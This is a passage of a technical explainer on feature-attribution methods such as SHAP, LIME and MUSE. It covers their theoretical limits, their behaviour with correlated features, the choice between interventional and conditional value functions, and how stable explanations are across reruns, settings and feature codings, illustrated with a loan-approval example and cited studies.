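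Suppose a user has only the attribution and wants to know whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. Any method of guessing has two worst-case success rates, one across models where the output rises and one across models where it falls. By the theorem, the two rates cannot add up to more than 100%, a total that a coin toss already reaches with 50% on each.

The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the case fixed and changes it elsewhere. This changes the outputs on the background data, which the attribution depends on, so the attribution can take any value. The same argument applies when the user asks whether the model responds at all to a small change in the feature, so a zero attribution does not establish that the model ignores the feature near the case.

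The theorem as stated doesn't cover the loan model, because the model's features are yes/no. But the job with the reversed sign shows that the same failure can still happen in this model.

A theorem about the worst model in a large class is weak evidence about the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge this and add two other kinds of evidence. They show that, for a simple family of one-feature curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the curve in 25% to 50% of cases. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test cases per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the attributions could predict the result. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment.

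The theorem doesn't cover MUSE, which produces no attributions, or LIME, whose weights need not add up to a particular total. In the experiments, LIME and two methods based on the model's gradient did much better than chance on some of the tables, but no method did so on the images. The version of LIME tested drew its perturbations close to the case. The default version for tables draws them from the whole range of the data, so it may not do as well.

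### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first decide exactly what they want to know, then find out by running the model on relevant inputs. For the loan applicant, this means running the model once for each change in the table above.

A continuous feature needs more runs, because the output could jump anywhere within the range of interest. If the output's rate of change has a known limit, testing enough random points will find any sizeable effect with high probability. In one example, the user wants to know whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The worst-case number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so this approach suits narrow questions.

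Padmanabhan and colleagues make a similar distinction in their guide for clinical researchers. They recommend SHAP or LIME to explain why a patient received a certain prediction. To show how changing one variable affects predicted risk, they recommend individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves or partial dependence plots. An ICE curve plots the results of querying the model directly for one patient as a single feature varies. A partial dependence plot averages these curves over many patients.

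The best defence of attributions is that the theorem doesn't affect their use for explaining how a prediction differs from an average. An analyst can report SHAP values for that purpose as long as nobody treats them as forecasts. Attributions can also suggest what to investigate, for example by ranking genes for a biologist to test.

Interventional SHAP gives exactly zero to any feature that the model never uses. If "patient ID" gets a value that differs from zero by more than sampling error in even one decision, the model must use it somewhere. A value of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature, as the job example showed.

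### How people read the outputs

Data scientists often use these tools without knowing what the numbers mean. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 of them a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP and six used a generalized additive model (GAM), a glass-box model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had prepared six common problems for them to find. In one, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the predictions at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed it.

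On average, participants found about 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, and concluded that nothing was wrong. The two agreed because both reflected the altered ages.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis measured in an explanation of a single prediction, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. Many thought it showed the model's prediction or the true label. These figures combine people who saw GAM charts with people who saw SHAP charts, but the GAM group read their charts more accurately.

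About half of the participants saw charts with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others, but no less confidence in the explanations, and they were just as willing to deploy the model.

People without technical training make the mistake that the loan example warns about. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had never studied machine learning. They showed each person a SHAP chart for someone who wanted a higher credit limit. All nine could tell which features had counted most and whether each had helped or hurt. They were then asked whether the score would go up or down if a certain feature increased, which the chart can't show. Four worked out an answer from the sign and size of the attribution.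 Three used the signs to decide what the applicant should change.

Seeing the right information did not reliably correct participants' mistakes. The researchers showed them the SHAP chart with ICE curves and a counterfactual explanation, which together could answer every question, but many kept using whichever chart they had found most intuitive. A chatbot that answered their questions with further explanations did little better, because it never told them why their first reading was wrong.

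Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot that recognised when a chart could not answer a question, explained why, and supplied an explanation that could. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise conclusions that a chart did not support. A bank could do something similar by printing "this does not predict what would happen if you changed this feature" beside each attribution, although the study did not test a fixed warning like this.

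Explanations can also fail to help people with a task. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes an experiment by Arora and colleagues in which people edited hotel reviews to lower a language model's confidence in its label while keeping the meaning clear to a human reader. LIME explanations of the individual reviews did not help them, but a list of word weights from a single linear model trained to imitate the language model on all the reviews did. The task required people to predict the effect of a change, so the result fits the loan example, where LIME's default weight for the job was far from the true loss.

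Another experiment, reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), tested whether SHAP values improve people's decisions. In it, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. Each case came with either no explanation or SHAP values from one of eight value functions. The participants decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence.

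None of the eight versions reliably made people more accurate, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm. With three of the versions, the odds of a higher confidence rating were about one and a half times the odds without an explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to a machine. Higher confidence doesn't prove that people followed the model more often, but a bank can't judge an explanation by how sure its staff feel after reading it.

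### Questions that none of the three answers

The declined applicant with no stable job and high debt wants to know what to do next. Querying the model directly can show that he needs to fix both problems. But neither direct queries nor the three methods can show whether he can find a job sooner than he can pay off his debt, or whether the bank will still be using the same model once he has done both. Even AReS, the successor to MUSE, uses only experts' estimates of how hard each change is for people in general.

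He may also want to know whether the decision was right. SHAP works from the bank's record, so it would give his debt the same −0.05 even if the bank had recorded the debt wrongly. The explanation can still help him notice the error. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under the EU's data protection law, some participants found a SHAP chart confusing or possibly misleading, but one said customers would at least "know where to further inquire". If the record is correct, the bank still needs a lending policy or repayment data to judge whether the decision was right.

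The bank may want to know what causes people to default, but an explanation can describe the model perfectly and still be badly wrong about causes. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a hospital model that predicted a lower risk of complications for patients with asthma, who did better because doctors treated them more aggressively. A correct attribution would show asthma lowering the predicted risk, and a hospital that concluded asthma itself lowers risk might withdraw the treatment that was keeping those patients safe.

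## When features are correlated

When two features always move together, you can't tell from real cases which of them a model uses. An explanation method can find out by trying inputs in which the two features differ, as LIME and interventional SHAP do, but no real case looks like that, so nobody has trained or tested the model on such inputs. Conditional SHAP and MUSE use only inputs like those in the data, so they can credit a feature that the model ignores or leave out one that it uses.

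### Two models that agree on every case

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal, perhaps because two departments record the same fact. Both are 1 in half the cases and 0 in the rest. One model outputs x₁ and another outputs x₂. Their outputs match for every real case and differ only on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data. The table shows how each method explains the output for a case with x₁ = x₂ = 1. Each pair of numbers gives the credit for x₁, then x₂.

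| Method | Model that outputs x₁ | Model that outputs x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Interventional SHAP | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| MUSE | a rule about either feature | a rule about either feature |

LIME switches each feature on and off separately, so its perturbations include (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its linear surrogate can match either model exactly at any kernel width.

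The two versions of SHAP differ in only one of the averages they use. For the model that outputs x₁, the averages are:

| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

When only x₂ is known, interventional SHAP keeps x₂ = 1 and takes x₁ from the background. Half of the resulting inputs are (1, 1) and half are (0, 1), so the average output stays at 0.5. Conditional SHAP averages only over real cases with x₂ = 1. These all have x₁ = 1 too, so their average is 1. Learning x₂ before x₁ therefore raises the average by 0.5. x₂ comes first in half of the orders, so its SHAP value is 0.25.

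MUSE can reproduce every label with the rules "if x₁ = 1, output 1" and "if x₁ = 0, output 0". The same rules with x₂ in place of x₁ score equally well on every part of the MUSE objective, so the choice between the two sets is arbitrary. Perfect fidelity therefore doesn't show which features a model uses.

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* uses a similar example to show that a rule about the wrong feature stops matching the model if the two features stop moving together. The paper's remedy, ROPE, chooses the explanation with the lowest worst-case error when a few features of each case shift by small amounts. If that error averages at most ε, the effect of a small change to one feature on the explanation differs from its effect on the black box by at most 2ε on average. But some of the shifted cases may be off-data inputs, so ROPE has to rely on the same kind of input as LIME to tell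 correlated features apart.

### What the model does off the data

The two models in the example behave sensibly on inputs that never occur. A trained model may not. Suppose a model gives the correct output on all real cases, but outputs a for the input (1, 0) and b for (0, 1). At (1, 1), interventional SHAP gives

φ(x₁) = (1 + a − b)/4 and φ(x₂) = (1 − a + b)/4

so the split depends entirely on two outputs that no user will ever see. If a = 5 and b = 0, x₁ gets 1.5 and x₂ gets −1, although the model outputs only 0 or 1 on real cases. LIME with a very wide kernel gives exactly twice these values, 3 and −2. Nothing in training would have corrected the output of 5, because the training data contained no case like (1, 0).

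*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves a general version of this. It treats an explanation as informative if learning it narrows down what the model could be. Interventional SHAP can be informative for models that are constant within each cell of a known grid. It can stop being informative when the data fill only a thin part of the input space, because the model's behaviour elsewhere can produce almost any explanation without changing its predictions on real data.

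Off-data inputs can arise even when no two features are correlated. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset with two independent features, x₁ and x₂, and an engineered third feature, x₃ = x₁x₂. If a SHAP program keeps x₁ and x₂ from the case being explained and draws x₃ from the background data, x₃ will almost never equal x₁x₂. Yet if x₁ and x₂ have standard normal distributions, x₃ is uncorrelated with both, so a table of pairwise correlations would not show the dependence.

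Some variants of SHAP make the problem worse. Kernel SHAP usually copies all the unknown features from the same background case, which keeps them consistent with one another. The joint-marginal version draws each unknown feature separately, so even those features may not fit together. In Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' experiment, fraud analysts rated this version the clearest of all, even though it can rely on cases that could not exist.

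### The case for interventional values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the example of two equal features to argue that conditional SHAP is conceptually wrong. They distinguish between a person's actual features and the numbers entered into the model. Paying off a debt may also change a person's credit rating, but an analyst can enter a different debt into the model and leave the rating as it is. The only causal fact the calculation needs is that the inputs cause the output. They therefore favor the interventional value function, which is the model's average output when the analyst fixes some inputs and lets the others vary as they usually do.

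On this view, x₂ should get zero from a model that outputs x₁, because changing x₂ never changes the output. Conditional SHAP gives it 0.25. This is consistent with Shapley's dummy property, which gives zero to a player who contributes nothing, because the property applies to the value function rather than to the model. The value function here is the conditional average, and knowing x₂ changes that average, so x₂ is not a dummy.

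*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows how large this unearned credit can be. In one example, a model outputs y² and ignores x. One rare case has x = 5 and y = 5, while every other case has x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2. The model outputs 25 for the rare case, 22.5 above its average. Conditional SHAP splits the 22.5 equally between x and y, because either value is enough to identify the case.

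In another of their examples, a model outputs 100x + y, and three combinations of x and y are equally common: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The conditional SHAP value of y is about 16 for (1, 0) but about −8 for (1, 1), even though y and the output are both higher for (1, 1). The second value is negative because half of the cases with y = 1 have x = 0, which lowers their average output.

The same problem affects data with continuous features. If no two patients share an exact value of any feature, each feature alone identifies the patient, so all features get equal credit whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional SHAP also assigned credit to the other seven. When the researchers added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical attributions. Averaging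 over patients with similar values instead of identical ones reduces the problem, but the attributions then depend on how similar the values have to be.

Sundararajan and Najmi favour baseline SHAP, which compares the case being explained with a single reference case. They suggest comparing a declined loan applicant with someone who shares her age and other unchangeable features, so that only features she can change receive credit. Baseline SHAP gives zero credit to features the model doesn't use, but it can still create inputs unlike those in the data when it mixes the two people's records.

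### The case for conditional values

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, take the conditional average as the right target and treat Kernel SHAP as a poor estimate of it. The difficulty is that an analyst rarely knows how the unknown features are distributed given the known ones. Aas and colleagues tried four ways to estimate this:

- assume that the features have a joint normal distribution
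- transform each feature to a normal distribution first, then do the same
- average over training cases, with more weight on those that resemble the case on its known features
- use the weighted average when at most three features are known, and one of the normal models otherwise

They tested these methods on simulated data for which they could calculate the true conditional values. With ten skewed features and a boosted-tree model, the average error was 1.182 for Kernel SHAP, 1.181 for Tree SHAP and 0.199 for the best combined method. In a simpler test with three normally distributed features and a linear model, Kernel SHAP did worse than every alternative once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

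They also explained a model that predicted mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. They sorted the features into 12 groups by correlation. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most according to conditional SHAP and lowered it most according to Kernel SHAP. Nobody knows the true conditional values for this customer, but the choice of method could reverse the explanation a bank gives.

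The simulations measured error against conditional values, so they show that Kernel SHAP estimates those values badly, but not that they are the right ones to estimate. Janzing and colleagues also measured error against the definition they already preferred. They used linear models and took the correct attribution to be each feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, which is the interventional SHAP value.

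*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) offers a test that depends less on either definition. They simulated 10,000 cases with 20 features. In 99% of them, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect these outliers with 100% accuracy. A good explanation of an outlier should give the largest attributions to those first five features.

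Interventional SHAP failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when the noise was lowest and for two-thirds when it was highest. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. The model was not at fault, because it correctly flags the outliers that interventional SHAP creates by combining part of a case whose hidden value is 0 with part of a case whose hidden value is 1. Interventional SHAP then compares a real outlier with a background full of these artificial ones, which is not the comparison a user wants.

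Frye and colleagues also trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD, based on their use of ten other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the original forest's conditional SHAP values, averaged over the data. These averaged values therefore measure how much each feature adds to accuracy, which suits the biologist who wants a ranking of genes to test.

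In their most contested example, they trained a neural network to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for relying on sex. The new model made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people. The interventional value for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, but the two models' conditional explanations were similar.

Janzing and colleagues' argument implies that a value of zero for sex is correct if the new model no longer responds to the sex column. Frye and colleagues object that the new model can reach nearly the same decisions by inferring sex from other columns, which a lender could arrange on purpose. An auditor has reason to worry about both the sex column and its substitutes. But a non-zero conditional value doesn't prove that the model infers sex, because the conditional method will give sex some credit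 in any model that uses occupation if men and women tend to have different jobs. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that observational data cannot establish whether a model's reasoning is fair without causal assumptions.

### The objection to both

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a catch-22. Interventional SHAP depends on how the model behaves on inputs outside its training data, and conditional SHAP depends on which features the analyst includes, even if the model doesn't use them.

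The loan model shows the second problem. Suppose the bank's records also contain an exact copy of the debt column, which the model ignores. The approved applicant's SHAP values are then:

| | Job | Debt | Copy of debt | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Conditional SHAP, copy left out | 0.150 | 0.150 | – | 0.100 |
| Conditional SHAP, copy included | 0.167 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.100 |

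Including the copy cuts the credit for debt by more than half and raises the credit for the job, though neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Debt and its copy together get 0.133, less than the 0.15 that debt got originally. The job gets more credit because debt or its copy is now more likely to come before it in the order, and a stable job adds more once low debt is known. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different results if only one included a close substitute for a sensitive feature.

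*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) makes the same two criticisms of conditional SHAP: redundant features change its values, and it can credit a feature merely because that feature stands in for another. This problem is constant in malware detection, since many features of a program file describe the same underlying structure.

Conditional values are also still difficult to estimate, because with M features the analyst needs a conditional distribution for each of the 2^M possible sets of known features. Frye and colleagues train a network either to generate realistic values for the unknown features or to predict the conditional average directly. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses networks that can make predictions on a new table without further training. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional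 Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that existing software, including Aas and colleagues' shapr package, gives no reliable confidence intervals for conditional importance over a whole dataset, and proposes a way to calculate them. Even with narrow confidence intervals, conditional importance would depend on which features the analyst includes.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are suitable only in the narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. This is a strong objection to calling a SHAP value "the importance" of a feature. It applies less to an analyst who states which value function they used and reports only what it measures.

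### Adding causal knowledge

An analyst who knows why two features are correlated can use that knowledge to divide the credit between them. Causal SHAP estimates what the model would output on average if someone changed the known features in the world and the other features responded. In Janzing and colleagues' proposal, by contrast, the analyst changes only the numbers entered into the model. Asymmetric SHAP keeps the conditional averages but uses only feature orders in which causes come before their effects.

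For the model that outputs x₁, the credit for x₁ and x₂ depends on what makes the two features equal:

| Reason the features are equal | Causal SHAP | Asymmetric SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| x₂ causes x₁ | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 |
| something else causes both | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |

When x₂ causes x₁, asymmetric SHAP gives all the credit to x₂, even though the model ignores it. This is reasonable for tracing the output back to its origin in the world, but misleading for a user who wants to know what the model uses. Causal SHAP gives x₂ half the credit for its indirect effect through x₁. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes how researchers have separated direct from indirect effects in causal SHAP, and notes that the method needs a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which. Shapley Flow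 gives credit to the arrows in such a graph instead of the features, according to *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024).

The analyst cannot tell from the data which row of the table applies, because x₁ and x₂ are equal in all three rows. Choosing a row takes outside knowledge, and a wrong causal graph can assign credit to the wrong feature. Asymmetric SHAP can work with a partial ordering of the features, but Kumar and colleagues consider its sensitivity to such prior knowledge a serious limitation.

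*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that needs no causal graph. The method fills in unknown features as interventional SHAP does, but discards inputs that are too unlike the data. Suppose x₁ and x₂ now agree in 90% of cases, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) each make up 5% of the data. For the model that outputs x₁, conditional SHAP gives 0.3 to x₁ and 0.2 to x₂. The restricted method gives 0.5 and 0 if the 5% combinations count as realistic, and 0.25 and 0.25 if they don't. If the features are always equal, it gives the same answer as conditional SHAP. *RelShap* notes that the restricted method's explanations may depend on the quality of the classifier that decides which inputs are realistic.

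### A procedure for correlated features

An analyst should first check how the features depend on one another. Aas and colleagues use Kendall's τ, which measures how consistently two features rise and fall together, even if the relationship isn't a straight line. Pairwise measures miss cases such as x₃ = x₁x₂, so the analyst can also train a simple, flexible model to predict each feature from all the others. If the model predicts a feature well, any method that varies that feature separately will create inputs unlike the real data.

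Aas and colleagues then group correlated features. They define the distance between two features as 1 − |τ| and repeatedly merge the closest groups, measuring the distance between two groups by their most distant pair of members. They add up the SHAP values within each group, and use the same groups for the whole dataset so that explanations of different people remain comparable.

It is better to treat each group as a single player when calculating SHAP values, so that its members are always known or unknown together. In the loan example, debt and its copy then get a combined 0.15 under both value functions, instead of the 0.133 that conditional SHAP gives when it treats them separately. If the groups are independent of one another, interventional and conditional SHAP give the same values, and neither needs off-data inputs. However, the explanation no longer shows which member of a group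 the model uses.

The analyst should then report the value function, the background data, the full list of features and the groups. Writing only "SHAP" is not enough because, according to Sarpong and Commey, the two value functions answer different questions. They regard interventional values as the natural choice for debugging a model, and conditional values for measuring how much a feature predicts in the observed data.

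If the groups still depend on one another, the analyst should calculate both interventional and conditional SHAP values and compare them. If a feature's interventional value is zero and its conditional value is large, the model probably doesn't use that feature but does use something correlated with it. Agreement is less informative, because the two versions can agree about the model's score and still differ about its decision. Suppose that, at the branch where every customer has either all three good features or none, half have all three. For one of those customers, both versions give each feature 0.10 when they explain the score. When they explain the decision, interventional SHAP gives 0.25 to job, 0.25 to debt and nothing to history, while conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.17.

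When the two versions disagree, a useful check, suggested by Frye and colleagues' outlier study, is to compare the model's outputs on the artificial inputs with its outputs on real cases. If the outputs look very different, the interventional values may mostly reflect the artificial inputs. The same check works for LIME's perturbations.

With MUSE, the analyst can remove a feature from the candidate rules and run the search again. If fidelity stays the same, the original rules were not evidence that the model uses that feature. To find out whether it does, she has to vary the feature independently of the features correlated with it, and state that the model was never tested on such inputs.

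## Testing whether an explanation repeats

An analyst comparing two explanations, such as one applicant's interventional and conditional SHAP values, first needs to know how much each would change if she reran the program. If a feature's weight moves by 0.05 between identical runs, a difference of 0.03 between two explanations may come from that variation alone.

Explanations change for four main reasons. The method may draw random samples, the analyst may choose different settings, the case may change slightly, or someone may code the features differently, for example by recording age in decades instead of years.

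| Source of change | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Exact Tree SHAP | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | perturbations | subsets of features, background cases | background cases, if the analyst samples them | cases in the dataset |
| Settings | kernel width, bins, number of features | background, output | value function, background, output | frequency threshold, weights, caps, features of interest |
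| Small change in the case | affects the weights | affects the values | affects the values | a different rule may apply |
| Feature coding | affects the weights | affects the values | affects the values | affects the candidate rules |

Tree SHAP has no random step, so the same trees and background data give the same values every time, apart from rounding. Kernel SHAP draws no random subsets when there are few enough to use them all, as in the loan model. The MUSE search also gives the same result every time if the dataset and weights are fixed, unless the program breaks ties at random.

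A repeatability test has to use the same trained model throughout, because retraining the model can change an explanation far more than rerunning the explanation method. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) found that, with 30 features, 11% of feature pairs had an unstable order when only Kernel SHAP's sampling varied, and 87% did when the explanations came from 20 separately trained neural networks.

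### Measuring how far two runs agree

Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings of the features, usually by absolute attribution. If a feature's rank differs by d between the runs and there are M features, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (M(M² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and around 0 for unrelated ones. With more than two runs, the analyst can average it over all pairs, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does for LIME.

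The Jaccard overlap compares only the top k features from each run. It is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one.

Suppose one run ranks five features in the order income, debt, history, savings, age, and a second run swaps two neighbours.

| Features swapped | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top three | First feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| income and debt | 0.9 | 1.0 | changes |
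| history and savings | 0.9 | 0.5 | stays the same |

The rank correlation is the same for both swaps, but only the first would change the main reason a bank gives an applicant. The overlap does not detect that swap. An analyst should therefore choose a measure that matches what the reader will see, and check the first feature separately if it matters most.

### Rerunning with new seeds

The simplest test for LIME or Kernel SHAP is to repeat the explanation with several random seeds, keeping everything else fixed. The analyst then increases the number of samples until the part of the ranking she plans to report stops changing.

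The approved loan applicant's LIME weights at the default kernel width (0.23 each for job and debt, 0.20 for history) were calculated assuming unlimited perturbations. With n perturbations, each weight has a standard error of about 0.2/√n, ignoring the ridge penalty.

| Perturbations | Standard error of each weight | Runs in which history outranks the job |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | about 15% |
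| 400 | 0.01 | about 2% |
| 5,000 | 0.003 | practically none |

Quadrupling the sample halves the error. *Shapley Values* (2025) confirms that sampled Kernel SHAP follows the same square-root rule. Job and debt have equal true weights, so each comes first in about half the runs however many perturbations are used, and the analyst should report them as tied.

Comparing separate runs shows the sampling error directly, but some researchers monitor a single run instead. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) stops sampling when the attributions barely change from one checkpoint to the next. This saves computation but makes the results look more stable than they are, because successive checkpoints share most of their samples. If each checkpoint adds 10% more samples to an average, the typical change is only about 30% of the error that remains.

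Explanations of text can need far more samples than researchers often use. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reran Kernel SHAP on Yelp reviews with different seeds. With 25 to 200 samples, a range common in earlier work, the average rank correlation between runs was only 0.16. The correlation rose with more samples.

A test of SHAP also needs to vary the background cases. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained each case five times with a new background of 100 cases each time, the number SHAP's tutorials commonly use. On a credit dataset with 9,000 test applicants, two explanations of the same neural network prediction had different top features 42.9% of the time. The dataset had ten features and the sampling budget covered all 1,024 subsets, so the background must account for nearly all of this variation. On two smaller datasets, the leading feature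 ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs.

Hwang and colleagues also compared the differences between runs with benchmarks based on random variation. On the credit dataset, almost none of the differences exceeded the benchmark when measured by the distance between the two lists of attributions, but 49% did when measured by the overlap of the top three features. The measures can disagree because a tiny change can reorder attributions that are close in value. Explanations of confident predictions on this dataset sometimes varied more than those of uncertain ones.

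A larger background makes explanations more repeatable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, increasing it from 50 cases to 200 cut the share of unstable pairs from 11% to 4% but took four times as much computation.

### Is SHAP more stable than LIME?

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured how much SHAP and LIME explanations vary when only the random seed changes. He trained a random forest on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then explained 120 cases three times with Kernel SHAP and five times with LIME. The median rank correlation between repeats was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Age's share of the total attribution typically varied by 0.09 percentage points in SHAP and 0.44 in LIME.

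Much of that gap may come from the number of inputs each method ran through the model. LIME used 5,000 perturbations, while Kernel SHAP used 1,500 subsets with 40 background cases each, or 60,000 inputs. If LIME's error follows the square-root rule, giving it 12 times as many perturbations would reduce a fivefold gap to about 1.5-fold.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on 50 cases from each of four datasets. They counted how many features at the top of the list had attributions that barely overlapped across runs, which they call k-stability. For a random forest, SHAP's k-stability was at least as high as LIME's on 74% of the heart-disease cases and on 96% to 100% of the cases in the other datasets. Both methods used the same number of samples, but a SHAP sample usually takes many more runs of the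 model.

LIME's stability also depends on the model it explains. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) reports LIME stability scores from 0.64 for one boosted-tree model on German credit data to 0.83 for a random forest on telephone customer data, and higher scores for SHAP. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) tested two types of model that predict the outcome of a business process from the steps so far. LIME was often stable on a dataset for one type of model but not for the other (a correlation of 0.43). LIME also became less stable as the sequences of steps grew longer, especially for a neural network.

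These studies support using SHAP when both methods run at typical settings on ordinary tables, but they don't establish that SHAP would still be more stable if both methods ran the model the same number of times.

### Changing the settings

The analyst tests a setting by changing it while keeping the seed fixed. For LIME, she might halve and double the kernel width. For either version of SHAP, she might use a different reasonable background, such as approved applicants instead of all applicants. For MUSE, she can change the weights or the frequency threshold.

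Changing the settings can change what an explanation measures, as the kernel width did for the loan applicant's job, so the analyst shouldn't average results from different settings as if they were repeated measurements. If a weight changes sign, the analyst should report both results with their settings.

In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) showed how a setting can hide the features that matter for a case. They simulated data with eight features and used a decision tree to divide the data into six groups. In each group, three of the features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data, ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group, and recorded the top three features each time.

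The selected features varied between runs. In several groups, LIME mostly chose the features that the tree used to separate the groups, instead of the ones that determined the label within the group. In one of these cases, the researchers reduced the spread of the perturbations tenfold, and LIME then found the right three features. With the wider spread, it had picked up the overall structure of the data instead of the local rule.

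In the same study, LIME gave mixed results on a text classifier with 92% test accuracy. For one document about cryptography, it consistently chose relevant words such as "crypto", but for another, most of the words it chose were uninformative. Its explanations were much steadier for a random forest that imitated COMPAS, a risk-scoring system for criminal defendants. For both defendants shown, LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race and age, over 50 runs. Zhang and colleagues called these explanations trustworthy, but consistency is weak evidence of that. It shows that sampling noise was small, but the forest may still differ from COMPAS itself.

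### Changing the case slightly

In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued that similar inputs should get similar explanations. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the paper, LIME explanations can be stable for linear models but are not always stable for nonlinear ones.

A common test uses a Lipschitz-type ratio, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the case:

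ratio = ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here e(x) is the list of attributions for case x, and x′ is a nearby case. The analyst tries several nearby cases and reports the largest ratio. She should rescale the features first, so that a year of age and a dollar of income don't count equally, and use the same seed for both explanations so that sampling noise doesn't inflate the ratio.

If the loan applicant's debt became high, SHAP's value for her job would fall from 0.15 to 0.05 and its value for debt from 0.15 to −0.15. The length of that change is √(0.10² + 0.30²) = 0.32. The two cases differ by 1 in a single feature, so the ratio of the change in explanation to the change in input is also 0.32.

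A high ratio is sometimes justified. This applicant's score would fall by 0.40, so her explanation should change. A high ratio is suspicious when the explanation changes a lot but the model's output hardly changes. Conti and colleagues describe a measure for this that divides by the change in output instead of the change in input. Even then, two cases can get the same score for different reasons and deserve different explanations. Tabular LIME also has the opposite problem, because its ratio can be zero between cases in the same bins even if the model treats them differently.

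Made-up neighbours may not resemble real data, so in *Locally Invariant Explanations*, Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues also compare each case's attributions with those of its nearest real neighbours. They measure the average difference and how often the signs agree. If a feature's attribution is positive for four neighbours and negative for one, its sign score is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. They argue that signs matter for advice, since it makes little sense to tell one applicant to raise her income and a very similar applicant to lower his.

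LINEX fits linear surrogates to several neighbourhoods of a case and limits the weight each can contribute. If a feature's coefficient is positive in one neighbourhood and negative in another, the contributions cancel and the feature drops out of the explanation. This makes explanations steadier, but the reader no longer learns that the model's response to the feature changes direction nearby.

### Changing how features are coded

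Patel's main experiment tested the effect of coding. He did not change the trained forest, but he replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before passing it to the forest. He tried three, five and ten bands, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people, and compared each explanation with the original.

| | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Codings in which age's attribution changed more than between reruns | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
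| Size of the change, as a multiple of the change between reruns | 2.4 to 59 | 0.06 to 3.2 |
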